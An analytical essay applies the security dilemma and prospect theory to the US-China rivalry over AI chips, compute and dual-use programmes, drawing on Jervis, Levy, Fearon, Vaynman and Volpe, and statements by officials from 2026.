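# The security dilemma in AI rivalry: how states and developers each come to see themselves as the defender

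## The security dilemma and the two models of conflict

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make another side less safe, so both can end up worse off even though neither wants a conflict. Political scientists developed the idea to explain arms races and wars between states, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence. On 7 October 2022, for example, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. US officials described the controls as a defence against a Chinese military equipped with American technology, while Chinese officials described them as an abuse of power that would hold back Chinese firms and preserve American dominance.

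Both groups of officials may have believed what they said. In the first years of the Cold War, scholars began to study how that can happen and why it is dangerous.

### Herz and Butterfield

The name comes from the political scientist John Herz. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), he traced the dilemma to any society in which groups live alongside each other without a higher authority, a condition political scientists call anarchy. Each group worries that others may attack or dominate it, so it acquires more power, which makes the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst. This competition can arise without an aggressor, and it has no natural stopping point because no group can ever feel entirely secure. Herz thought the nuclear standoff of his day was an extreme form of a problem as old as human society.

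The English historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time by considering how people remember wars. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he wrote that people see only the enemy's sins while the fighting lasts. Long afterwards, the historian often finds that each side was half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and that a predicament had set them at odds. Butterfield did not excuse either side, since perfect saints would hardly have fought, but he argued that in such a predicament ordinary greed and stubbornness are enough to cause a war, without a criminal on either side.

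Butterfield called the security dilemma "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and argued in a 1951 book that statesmen had no prospect of overcoming the distrust it creates. Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008), an article on Herz's thought.

### How satisfied states come to arm

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, developed the idea into something closer to a working model in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The paper begins with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the rest get nothing. Each hunter's first choice is that everyone hunts the stag, followed by chasing a rabbit while the others stay at their posts, and then by everyone chasing rabbits. The worst outcome for him is staying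 at his post while another hunter leaves. In the analogy, chasing a rabbit stands for acquiring weapons. Mutual restraint is everyone's first choice, but it still fails if they distrust each other enough, because whoever trusts wrongly gets the worst result.

Jervis found the same ranking in a British army memorandum of 1903. Britain and Russia could each build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum's author reasoned that a railway built only by Britain would give it a defensive advantage, while one built only by Russia would give Russia an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. He concluded that Britain should build, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side might. He also seems not to have noticed that he was calling a railway to the same place defensive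 if Britain built it and offensive if Russia did.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends mostly on how much a state would lose by wrongly trusting another. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could safely wait until an aggressor had revealed itself. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, so its statesman Metternich claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states. British leaders did not need such a doctrine and rejected it.

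### Uncertainty without error

The security dilemma can arise even when states read each other's present aims correctly, because governments cannot bind their successors and those aims may change.

Suppose two governments are both security seekers, meaning that they would accept the status quo (the existing distribution of power, access or rules) if they felt safe. Each reasonably estimates from its evidence a 10% chance that the other is or will become an expander, a party that wants gains even when it is safe (often called a "greedy state" in the literature). An expander would inflict a loss of 100 on a government it caught unarmed. Arming costs 5 and removes the danger, while staying unarmed carries an expected loss of 10, so both governments arm. Both are now poorer and face a stronger neighbour, although neither made a mistake. They have also learned nothing about each other, because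 an expander would have armed too.

Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, puts conflicts of this sort in a separate class because the state deliberately takes measures it knows are threatening. Misperception is an additional factor that makes these conflicts worse. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, used the term broadly to cover inaccurate inferences, miscalculated consequences and wrong guesses about how others will react. He held that war can occur even when both sides see each other accurately.

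The misperception that most deepens the dilemma is a double failure of empathy, which Jervis had already described in 1978. Leaders know that their own arms are for defence and assume that the rival knows it too. If the rival arms in reply, they conclude that he is planning an attack, because they think he has nothing to fear. When US senators examined the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that it was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be the target should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one pursues. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By that reasoning, a Soviet protest could only be evidence of aggressive intent.

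### Opposite remedies for the same behaviour

Under the deterrence model, a rival that builds up its forces wants to expand and is testing how far it can go. Concessions persuade it that it can go further, so the remedy is to arm, threaten and hold firm. Under the spiral model, the rival seeks security and is arming out of fear. Threats confirm that fear and lead it to arm more, so the remedy is reassurance.

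Jervis set out both models in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe what they share: in each, states cause war by adopting policies that they falsely expect to make the other side comply. The models differ over which policy causes war and which false belief leads states to adopt it. According to the notes, carrots and sticks sometimes both work and sometimes both fail, but often one works where the other makes things worse. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) applies the same choice to current US policy. If China and Russia are greedy states, the standard advice is that the United States should strengthen its military advantages, communicate its resolve and try to weaken both countries. If a rival is insecure, the answer is less simple because policymakers must consider the security dilemma.

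It is hard to tell which kind of rival a state faces. A common test is whether the rival has more arms than it needs for defence. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler's arms programme was defensive. Chamberlain replied that German forces were already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what further arms were for. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States had insisted on limiting Japan to 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers, while Japan wanted 70%. A Japanese spokesman drew the same inference as Chamberlain, saying that the extra margin was what made an American attack possible. Chamberlain's suspicion was sound, but Jervis warned that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states underestimate how much they threaten others.

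Reassurance is not necessarily the safe default. Many British leaders believed that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, and they expected Hitler to want only limited redress of legitimate grievances. Their policy was well suited to a Germany content with the status quo, but in Jervis's judgement it "helped destroy Europe". A rival's intentions can remain unclear even in hindsight. In his 1988 essay, Jervis wrote that scholars still could not be sure whether Britain had read German intentions correctly before 1914.

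### Two variables and four worlds

Jervis also proposed that two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. The offence-defence balance is how easy or cheap it is to attack or overtake a rival compared with protecting oneself. Distinguishability is how well an outsider can tell defensive or civilian capabilities from offensive or military ones.

The offense-defense balance affects arms races by determining how much each side must spend to answer the other's buildup. Suppose one side adds forces worth 100 and the other can restore its safety for 50. The first side then needs only 25 to respond, and the additions keep shrinking until the race ends, with the two sides having spent about 200 in total. If restoring safety costs 150 instead, the next response costs 225, and the race continues until money or patience runs out, or war breaks out. (The figures are illustrative; the shrinking series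 follows Jervis's reasoning.) The balance also matters in a crisis, when leaders must decide whether to strike with the forces they already have or wait. If attacking is easier than defending, the side that waits may lose everything.

Distinguishability is how easily states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fort cannot occupy a neighbour's land, so a state that relies mainly on forts can be safe without alarming anyone, and other states can recognise it as defensive. They also get warning of an attack, since an aggressor would first have to build offensive weapons. The distinction is often unclear, though. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, and Hitler built fortifications too. Jervis thought a rough distinction would often be enough, as long as practical people could agree on the clear cases.

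The variables combine into four worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | The worst world. Security seekers behave like aggressors, and crises tend to become wars. Nearest case: Europe before 1914. | The dilemma operates, but more weakly, and rivals' security needs may be compatible. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
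| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Security seekers can act differently from expanders, and others get warning. | The mildest world, doubly stable. Example: Europe in the first decade of the 20th century, had its leaders understood their weapons. |

Jervis conceded that no case fits the worst world completely. Germany's ill-chosen policy explains much of what happened before 1914, and his theory does not easily explain how the powers got through several earlier crises without war. Still, leaders at the time thought the attacker had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures. Once war seemed likely, each had a strong reason to mobilise first.

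His example of the mildest world is a counterfactual set in Europe in much the same years. Trenches and machine guns in fact heavily favoured the defence. Had the decision makers known this, France and Germany could each have sat behind a strong frontier, and nobody would have gained by moving first. The two cases differ mainly in what leaders believed about nearly the same weapons, so a mistake about technology can put rivals in the worst world when a much safer one is open to them.

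### Mutual defender misperception

In mutual defender misperception, each side sees itself as defending the status quo and wrongly believes the other is seeking gains at its expense. This is narrower than the security dilemma, which requires only uncertainty about the other side's intentions. If one side really is trying to expand, its rival has read it correctly, and the deterrence model applies.

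For both sides to see themselves as the defender, they must first disagree about what the status quo is. If they agree on it, a side that moves beyond it knows that it is doing so. Agreement gets harder as the list of things to defend grows. The French diplomat Jules Cambon wrote in 1930 that security meant more than a people's homeland and overseas territories; it also included their economic interests and the world's respect. Jervis observed that states that define security this broadly will almost surely clash. Since people feel a loss more keenly than a gain, a side that believes its version of the status quo is slipping away has a strong motive to fight for it.

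The acts in dispute must also be ambiguous, like the railway to Seistan, because an act that only an aggressor would take leaves little room for this mistake. Finally, observers must attribute the acts to ambition rather than fear. Jervis noted in 1988 that when a rival does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision makers usually conclude that they misread its motives, and seldom that they misread the situation it faced. An observer who allowed for fear might still arm as a precaution, but would not treat the rival's arms as proof of greed.

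The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 comes close to having all of these features. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that the Royal Navy could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel. Jervis called the British position half correct because Germany had built its navy to use against Britain, so the rivalry was not purely a security dilemma, and few real cases will be.

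### The parties and the things in dispute

The parties to the AI rivalry are the United States, China and the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The parties contend over compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models, which the United States sought to ration with its October 2022 export controls. They also contend over capabilities, meaning what the models can do, and over safety rules, meaning the laws, standards and voluntary commitments that limit how companies build and release their models.

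In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) applied the theory to the two governments four years before the chip controls. He argued that AI adds to their dilemma because nobody knows how armed forces will use it or how powerful it will become, and because commercial firms develop it and it has both civilian and military uses. He considered strict export controls on both sides, but expected them to intensify the dilemma because markets also reveal what a rival can do.

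The theory fits the companies less well than the governments. Herz wrote about groups and individuals as well as states, but always ones with no higher authority over them. No authority can make rules that bind both Washington and Beijing, but the US government can make rules for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies compete partly over what those rules will be.

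## How both sides come to see themselves as the defender

Two governments can sincerely disagree about the status quo because the facts alone do not determine what counts as a loss. A Chinese official who compares the chip market under the October 2022 controls with the market before them sees a loss, while an American official who thinks the earlier sales should never have happened sees the correction of a mistake. Each is using a different reference point, the term for the outcome against which a person measures gains and losses. Psychological research on reference points suggests how both officials could come to feel that they are the ones under attack.

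### Reference points and loss aversion

According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point and weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky rejected economists' traditional assumption that people judge an outcome by where it leaves them. Under that assumption, someone with $1,000 should feel the same about it whether she had $900 or $1,100 the day before.

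Much of the early evidence for the endowment effect came from experiments with coffee mugs. The economist Jack Knetsch gave some participants a mug and others a chocolate bar, and a few minutes later let them swap. *The Endowment Effect* (Ericson and Fuster, 2013) reports that 90% of those who started with the chocolate kept it, while only 11% of those who started with the mug traded it for the chocolate. Among people who started with neither, 44% chose the chocolate. In related experiments, owners wanted around $7 for a mug that buyers would pay around $3 for.

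Participants had owned these things for minutes, and only because of a random draw. So people do not seem to need long ownership or a good claim before they resist giving something up.

### Gains settle in faster than losses

Jervis (1992), in *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion*, was among the first to apply prospect theory to international politics. The political scientist Jack Levy's *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* cites him for the finding that people adjust to gains almost at once and to losses slowly. Levy had already described the consequences for states in several articles, including one on bargaining in 1996. He proposed that leaders soon treat a gain as theirs and take greater risks to defend it than the odds and stakes justify. He also proposed that they do not adjust to a loss, and take excessive risks to recover what they had.

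Suppose one state seizes a border province from another. Its leaders soon count the province as part of their country and would see returning it as a loss. The leaders who lost it still count it as part of theirs. Both governments now believe they are defending their own territory, and no border can satisfy both. Levy also thought it easier to deter an adversary from making gains than from recovering losses. If he is right, deterrence is harder when each side believes it is only holding or recovering what belongs to it.

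The chip controls could work the same way. After four years, American officials may see the advantage the controls gave them as part of the status quo, and any relaxation as a concession. Chinese officials whose baseline is still the market before the controls would see the same relaxation as the partial return of something the United States took from them, and would be unlikely to offer much in exchange.

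People can also feel the loss of something they never had. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what a person recently expected to happen. Ericson and Fuster illustrate this with someone who owns a mug but expects to end up with a pen. She may give up the mug for the pen even if she likes the mug slightly more, because keeping the mug feels like losing the pen. Levy concluded that a reference point away from the status quo is destabilising, since it pushes people to change their situation when loss aversion would otherwise lead them to keep it.

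Even if its own models keep improving, a country that expected to catch up in AI could experience a barrier as a loss, and one that expected to stay ahead could experience a rival's progress the same way.

A person may have several reference points at once. Ericson and Fuster describe an employee whose $9,800 bonus is more than she expected and more than last year's, but less than her colleague's and just short of a round $10,000. Governments have at least as many reference points available, and much depends on which one their officials use.

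### Claims that add up to more than there is

Suppose side A thinks it deserves 70% of the world's frontier compute, and side B thinks it deserves 50%. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least one side must get less than it thinks it deserves.

| Division (A / B) | A's perceived loss | B's perceived loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 70 / 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 / 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
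| 50 / 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 / 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The two sides' perceived losses add up to at least 20 points however they divide the compute. Building more compute does not reduce these losses, because each side claims a share of the total.

Neither claim has to be outlandish. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, an earlier formal model of such disputes, distinguishes reference points based on power, equity, versions of the status quo, and wanting everything. Side A might base its 70% claim on what it holds today, while side B might base its 50% claim on the idea that equals should have equal shares.

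The two sides might try to escape the dilemma by trading concessions. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Suppose each side would give up something it values at 10 and receive something it values at 20. Without loss aversion, each would come out 10 ahead. With losses weighted 2.25 times, each side counts its own concession as a loss of 22.5, so both refuse. Both would accept only if each concession were worth at least 2.25 times as much to the receiver as to the giver. adambrown.info's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a summary of work on political choice, infers that each side will think it is offering more than it is getting.

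Some concessions may be easier to trade. The experiments that showed a gap between buying and selling prices for mugs showed no such gap for tokens that participants could redeem for a fixed amount of cash. A government that imposes a restriction purely as a bargaining chip might likewise give it up without demanding more than it is worth, at least until its officials start to see it as part of the status quo.

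### Why a certain loss makes a gamble attractive

Loss aversion does not explain escalation by itself. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a loss of size x has a value of −2.25·x^0.88. A certain loss of 20 scores about −31.4, while an even chance of losing 40 or nothing scores about −28.9. The average loss is 20 in both cases, but the gamble scores higher, so a side facing the certain loss would prefer to gamble.

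The exponent of 0.88 produces this result. Because it is below 1, each further point of loss hurts a little less than the one before, which psychologists call diminishing sensitivity. With an exponent of exactly 1, the two options would tie. The weight of 2.25 is not the cause, because it magnifies the losses of a failed gamble too. Without it, the gamble still scores higher, at about −12.8 against −14.0.

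This effect is fairly small. The side would prefer the gamble until the possible loss reached about 44, an average loss of 22, so it would accept a policy about 10% worse on average than conceding. Loss aversion can also restrain a side that is content with what it has. Given equal chances of winning or losing 20, that side would score the win at 14.0 and the loss at −31.4, so it would decline the gamble.

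In the compute example, a 60/40 division leaves each side 10 points short of its claim. Suppose they could instead hold a contest that each is equally likely to win, with the winner getting its full claim, so that the result is either 70/30 or 50/50. Each side compares a certain loss of 10, which scores −17.1, with an even chance of losing 20 or nothing, which scores −15.7. If the contest itself causes small enough losses, both prefer it, although on average it gives neither of them more compute.

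Some laboratory evidence supports this. In bargaining experiments by Miettinen et al. (2019), the disadvantaged party could respond to an impasse by escalating, at a cost to both parties, and a random draw then decided the winner. Disadvantaged parties escalated more often when the outcomes of escalation were riskier. This fits a model in which falling further behind matters less to people the further behind they already are.

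### When no settlement satisfies both sides

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, given that fighting is costly and they could agree on the likely result beforehand. In his model, sides A and B dispute a prize of size 1. A wins a conflict with probability p, and conflict costs the two sides c_A and c_B. If neither side is risk-seeking, A will accept any share of at least p − c_A, and B will let A have any share up to p + c_B. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. Such a range exists whenever conflict is costly, so Fearon looked for the causes of war in private information and in promises that states cannot credibly make.

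Maresca (2025), in *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, keeps Fearon's game but has the players choose as prospect theory predicts. In the simple version each side feels entitled to the whole prize, so any settlement is a loss for both. A then accepts a share x only if

x ≥ 1 − [w(1 − p) + c_A/λ]^(1/β),

and B accepts it only if

x ≤ [w(p) + c_B/λ]^(1/β).

The weight on losses is λ, and β is the exponent that produces diminishing sensitivity. The function w turns a probability into the weight people give it when they choose.

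With loss weighting alone, the limits become p − c_A/λ and p + c_B/λ. A λ of 2.25 narrows the range in the example from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.46–0.54, but no value of λ closes it. The range narrows only because Maresca applies λ to the disputed prize and not to the costs of conflict. If the costs counted as losses too, λ would cancel out and the range would be as wide as Fearon's.

Diminishing sensitivity can close the range by itself. So can probability weighting. People tend to underweight moderate probabilities, so at even odds both sides underweight their chance of losing. Maresca proves that when each side wants everything, even a slight degree of either effect rules out a settlement if the costs of conflict are low enough. With the 1992 values for λ and β and no probability weighting, his equations imply that evenly matched sides cannot settle if conflict costs each of them less than about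 0.098, or a tenth of the prize. If costs count as losses too, this threshold falls to about 0.043.

Most rivals do not feel entitled to everything, and Maresca's full model allows for any pair of reference points. If the claims are incompatible, the range of settlements both sides would accept can disappear even when conflict is costly, but only if the biases are strong enough. A range remains when A claims 70% of the compute and B claims 50%. At even odds, with the 1992 values, no probability weighting and no cost of conflict, A would accept any share above about 46% and B would let A have up to about 62%. The two sides can settle because a conflict over all the compute would also endanger the shares that each already considers safe.

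The contest over 20 points had a different result because neither side risked more than the disputed margin. This suggests that two sides with incompatible baselines are more likely to make a series of limited moves than to enter an all-out conflict. The AI rivalry has so far consisted mostly of limited moves, though it is hard to say how much psychology explains this.

Maresca advises trying to change the reference points. If they are the obstacle, sharing information or making promises more credible may achieve little.

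### A lead to keep and a right to develop

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at an event in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. He added that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", not even the large US defence budget (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) had reported similar remarks in June. Bessent has also rejected slowing down, saying "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

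In Bessent's account, the American lead is part of what keeps the United States safe, so losing it would mean losing security. He warned about China moving ahead, not drawing level, and a government that feared only being overtaken could live with parity. But The Straits Times linked his remarks to American worries about Chinese models that are nearly as powerful as American ones and much cheaper to use. At least some of the concern in Washington therefore begins before China is ahead.

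Five days after Bessent spoke, a magazine of China's internet regulator published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listing six risks from AI. The fourth, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, was that certain countries were using their advantages in models and computing power to hold others back. Chen wrote that they did this in the name of national security, through company blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed systems. He did not name the United States. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we firmly oppose hegemonism and technological barriers".

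In October 2026, the director of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University in Shanghai put the Chinese claim more directly, writing in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that China "will not relinquish its right to develop advanced technologies". Calling this development a "right" treats an expectation about the future as something that another country can take away. In the director's view, the United States suffers from "hegemonic anxiety" and mistakes a narrowing of its advantage for an attack on its security. China responds to American constraints by strengthening its innovation and self-defence, and Washington may then see that response as a "new threat" and add restrictions.

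This is close to the spiral model, except that only one side misreads the other. The director did not consider that American officials might be frightened for reasons China could do something about.

People can also take their baseline from the past. In the commentary *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？*, Li (2026), who heads a technology institute at a Chinese think tank, recalls a golden age of scientific exchange between the two countries. American AI pioneers such as Herbert Simon lectured in China in the 1970s, and researchers from both countries later worked together on deep learning. Li blames the US government for turning away from that cooperation and trying to lock in its technological dominance. The controls are a departure from the status quo for someone who starts from those years of open exchange, while Bessent starts from the American lead and would see China's overtaking it as the departure.

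Both sides also describe their ambitions as protection. Chen's article warned about the risks of AI but also urged China to seize its opportunities early. NDTV Profit quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, as saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and that this is why it is so committed to AI leadership. Like Bessent, Gao thinks his own country must lead so that the other cannot dominate. If both governments need to lead to feel safe, their claims cannot both be met.

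However, these statements were public, and the speakers had other reasons to talk about losses. Bessent seems to have been addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, and Chen was arguing for stronger security reviews and more research on Chinese chips. A side seeking to expand would probably say much the same things to win public support, so the statements are better evidence of the baselines each side claims than of what its officials privately feel.

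### Doubts about loss aversion, and about governments

Researchers still disagree about how general loss aversion is. Gal (2006) argued in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* that people often stay with what they have simply because they lack a clear reason to change. He asked 110 undergraduates to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and to say whether they would swap it for one from the other city. More than 85% said they would keep their coin, although a swap would have cost them nothing. Gal thinks the mug experiments show the same inertia, because most people have no precise idea what a mug is worth to them.

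If Gal is right, inertia might still explain why governments are slow to exchange concessions, but not why they would take risks to recover a loss. The claim that they would take such risks depends on diminishing sensitivity, which Gal's coin experiment does not test.

Other critics think loss aversion appears only under certain conditions. Social Science Space's *Case Re-opened* describes six experiments in which Eyal Ert and Ido Erev changed how people weighed losses and gains by altering the stakes or the option that preserved the status quo. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, reviews the evidence and concludes that the effect appears mostly when the stakes are material and turning down a bet is not simply the default. Governments arguing over AI meet at least the first condition. Ericson and Fuster acknowledge that some changes in experimental procedure make the endowment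 effect disappear, but still consider loss aversion the leading explanation for it.

Levy notes that people's usual willingness to gamble when facing losses may not hold when the losses are catastrophic. The defeat Bessent fears most, after which "nothing else would matter", would surely be catastrophic, so prospect theory may be least reliable in that case.

Prospect theory is also a theory of individuals. Levy considered this a more serious difficulty than any doubt about the experiments, because the theory does not explain how a group of officials reaches a decision or how two states respond to each other. A cabinet could dampen its members' biases or amplify them. adambrown.info's *levy prospect theory rational choice and international relations*, a set of notes on the article, adds that foreign policy rarely offers an option without risk. The choice between a certain loss of 20 and a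 gamble is therefore too simple. A government that makes a concession cannot be sure what it will lose, because the rival might reciprocate or demand more.

Movsisyan (2021) tries to apply the idea to states in the dissertation *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*. Movsisyan argues that a state that expects to lose power accepts more risk than one that expects to gain it, and tests this on cases that include the Cuban missile crisis. Such cases can show that threatened states took risks, but it is much harder to show that they took more risks than a cool calculation of their interests would have justified.

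Identifying the reference point may be the hardest problem. Levy called the way people choose one "highly subjective, poorly understood, and basically unexplored", and later work on expectations has only partly explained it. An analyst who already knows that a government escalated can nearly always find some reference point from which it was facing a loss. An explanation based on loss is more convincing if officials stated their reference point before they acted.

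Incompatible claims would be a problem even without loss aversion. If two governments weighed gains and losses equally but claimed 70% and 50% of the same compute, they could not both get what they claimed, and each could sincerely believe the other was asking for too much.

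## Why peaceful and hostile AI programmes look alike

A government can learn little about whether a rival has hostile aims by looking at the AI that the rival builds. A country may train a large model to sell it to businesses, to find weaknesses in its own networks before intruders do, or to break into someone else's networks, and most of the work is the same in all three cases.

Jervis's distinguishability is the ability to tell offensive arms from defensive ones. An observer of an AI programme must first work out whether the programme is military at all.

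### What an outsider can see

The chips, data, algorithms and staff that go into a model can serve more than one purpose. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them for whoever runs it, and that person can choose whether to repair or exploit a flaw after much of the hard work is done.

Armed forces increasingly rely on public cloud computing, general-purpose models and civilian researchers, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). A country's commercial data centres could therefore do some military work even if the country hid nothing.

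Satellites can photograph data centres as well as missile silos, but counting data centres measures only computing capacity. A model's capability also depends on its training methods and data, which satellite images do not show. The finished model is a set of files that its owner can quickly copy or repurpose.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear power, where reactors run on low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors have something to measure. It concludes that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible", which seems too strong. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers chips that could enforce limits on their own use, suggests that intelligence agencies may in many cases be able to find all the relevant military sites. It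 also warns that some dangerous military uses may need no easily detected site and could run on nominally civilian chips. An outsider may therefore be able to confirm that a rival runs military AI in one place, but it is much harder to confirm that the rival runs none anywhere else.

### Why missiles were easier to limit

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied how the overlap between civilian and military technology affects arms control. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, discusses their comparison of missiles with biological weapons. Missile silos are large, immobile and distinctive, whereas a fermenter can be used to make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

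Vaynman and Volpe pair distinguishability with a second property, integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. If civilian and military versions look alike, a state has to inspect closely to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, close inspections also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. They sorted 24 technologies by these two properties and compared the results with past attempts to limit those technologies.

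| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Best prospects for agreement. | Warships. Agreements are possible if they avoid intrusive inspection. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology. Agreements are possible with intrusive inspection. | Satellites since about 1970, drones and cyber weapons. Agreements nearly always fail. |

A technology can move between these cells. During the 1964 talks on freezing missile numbers, Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

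Peaceful and hostile spacecraft can be hard to tell apart. By the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had, or were developing, spacecraft that could manoeuvre close to others, and one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the Shuttle civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration later told Congress that they could expose too much about other American systems.

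Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category as satellites, because signs of military use would lie deep inside the software, and a government that opened its software to inspectors would risk revealing much else. They suggest that states might do better to agree on limits to how they use AI than on limits to what they possess, although other states would then learn of a violation only after it had done harm.

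Their explanation leaves out differences between countries, since the same technology can alarm a government in one country's hands and not in another's.

### How institutions blur a country's programme

Taiwan has long dominated the manufacture of advanced chips, yet China's much weaker chip industry worries Washington more. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kot, 2025), argues that governments judge a technology partly by the political economy of the country that holds it.

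How easily civilian technology can be put to military use depends partly on two factors. The first is state-business relations, or how far private companies must serve the aims of the state. The stronger that obligation, the more easily a government can make companies divert a civilian product to military use. The second is civil-military integration, or how far civilian and military industries share technology, staff and facilities. Where they share a lot, civilian advances may reach the armed forces without coercion. The two factors don't always go together, since a state-owned company might make only consumer goods and an independent one only weapons.

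China loosened its control over business and then tightened it. Mao's government left no real distinction between public and private business, but the reforms that began in 1978 gradually made room for private companies. In 2002 the Communist Party formally admitted capitalists as members. Many Western observers assumed China was on its way to ordinary capitalism. When former president George H. W. Bush visited in 1998, Premier Zhu Rongji tried to explain that China was turning state enterprises into corporations, not privatising them. Bush reportedly replied, "We know what's going on."

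Under Xi Jinping, the state has reasserted its authority. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist national intelligence work. State bodies have also bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of several technology companies. One of these stakes let the internet regulator name a director at the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

From the late 1970s, Chinese reformers converted arms factories to civilian production, and by the end of the 1990s civilian goods made up more than 80% of the defence sector's output. This created many commercial companies with a military past. Later the armed forces wanted technology that civilian companies were better at making, and in 2016 China made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy.

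Kot cites a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, that identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the Chinese military in 2020. About 61% were private technology companies. But according to official Chinese sources, fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies did any military work in 2016. Both figures can be true because the private suppliers may be a small share of all private companies. An American official who cannot tell which companies are suppliers has a reason to suspect all private companies.

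### From suspect companies to a suspect country

Kot then traces how American export policy changed as China became easier or harder to assess. The United States embargoed nearly all trade with China from the Korean War until 1971 because it assumed that anything China gained would eventually help the Chinese military. In the 1980s, it wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and sold it some military equipment. Neither policy required the United States to distinguish Chinese civilians from the Chinese military.

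That changed after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, when the United States banned arms sales but American companies still wanted Chinese customers. Washington responded by treating civilian and military buyers differently. Under a 1996 rule, exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in China without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. A 2007 rule confirmed the general policy of approving exports for civilian use and denying those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. As late as 2020, about $22.6 billion of American exports to China fell under export controls, and nearly 98% of them went without a licence.

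The Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, shows the approach coming under strain. By April 2025 it included 1,065 Chinese entities, according to Kot's count. Russia had the most, with 1,083, and the United Arab Emirates was third, with 185. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entities listed for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 to 712, which accounted for about two-thirds of the additions Kot counted.

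A company that is listed individually can evade the listing by resuming business under another name. A listing can also be hard to defend in public. After the phone maker Xiaomi sued, the Defense Department removed it from a separate list of Chinese military companies. Some analysts suspected that the department had evidence but did not want to disclose classified intelligence in court. According to Kot, the government addressed this difficulty with the October 2022 controls, which made the destination country matter more than the buyer for advanced chips.

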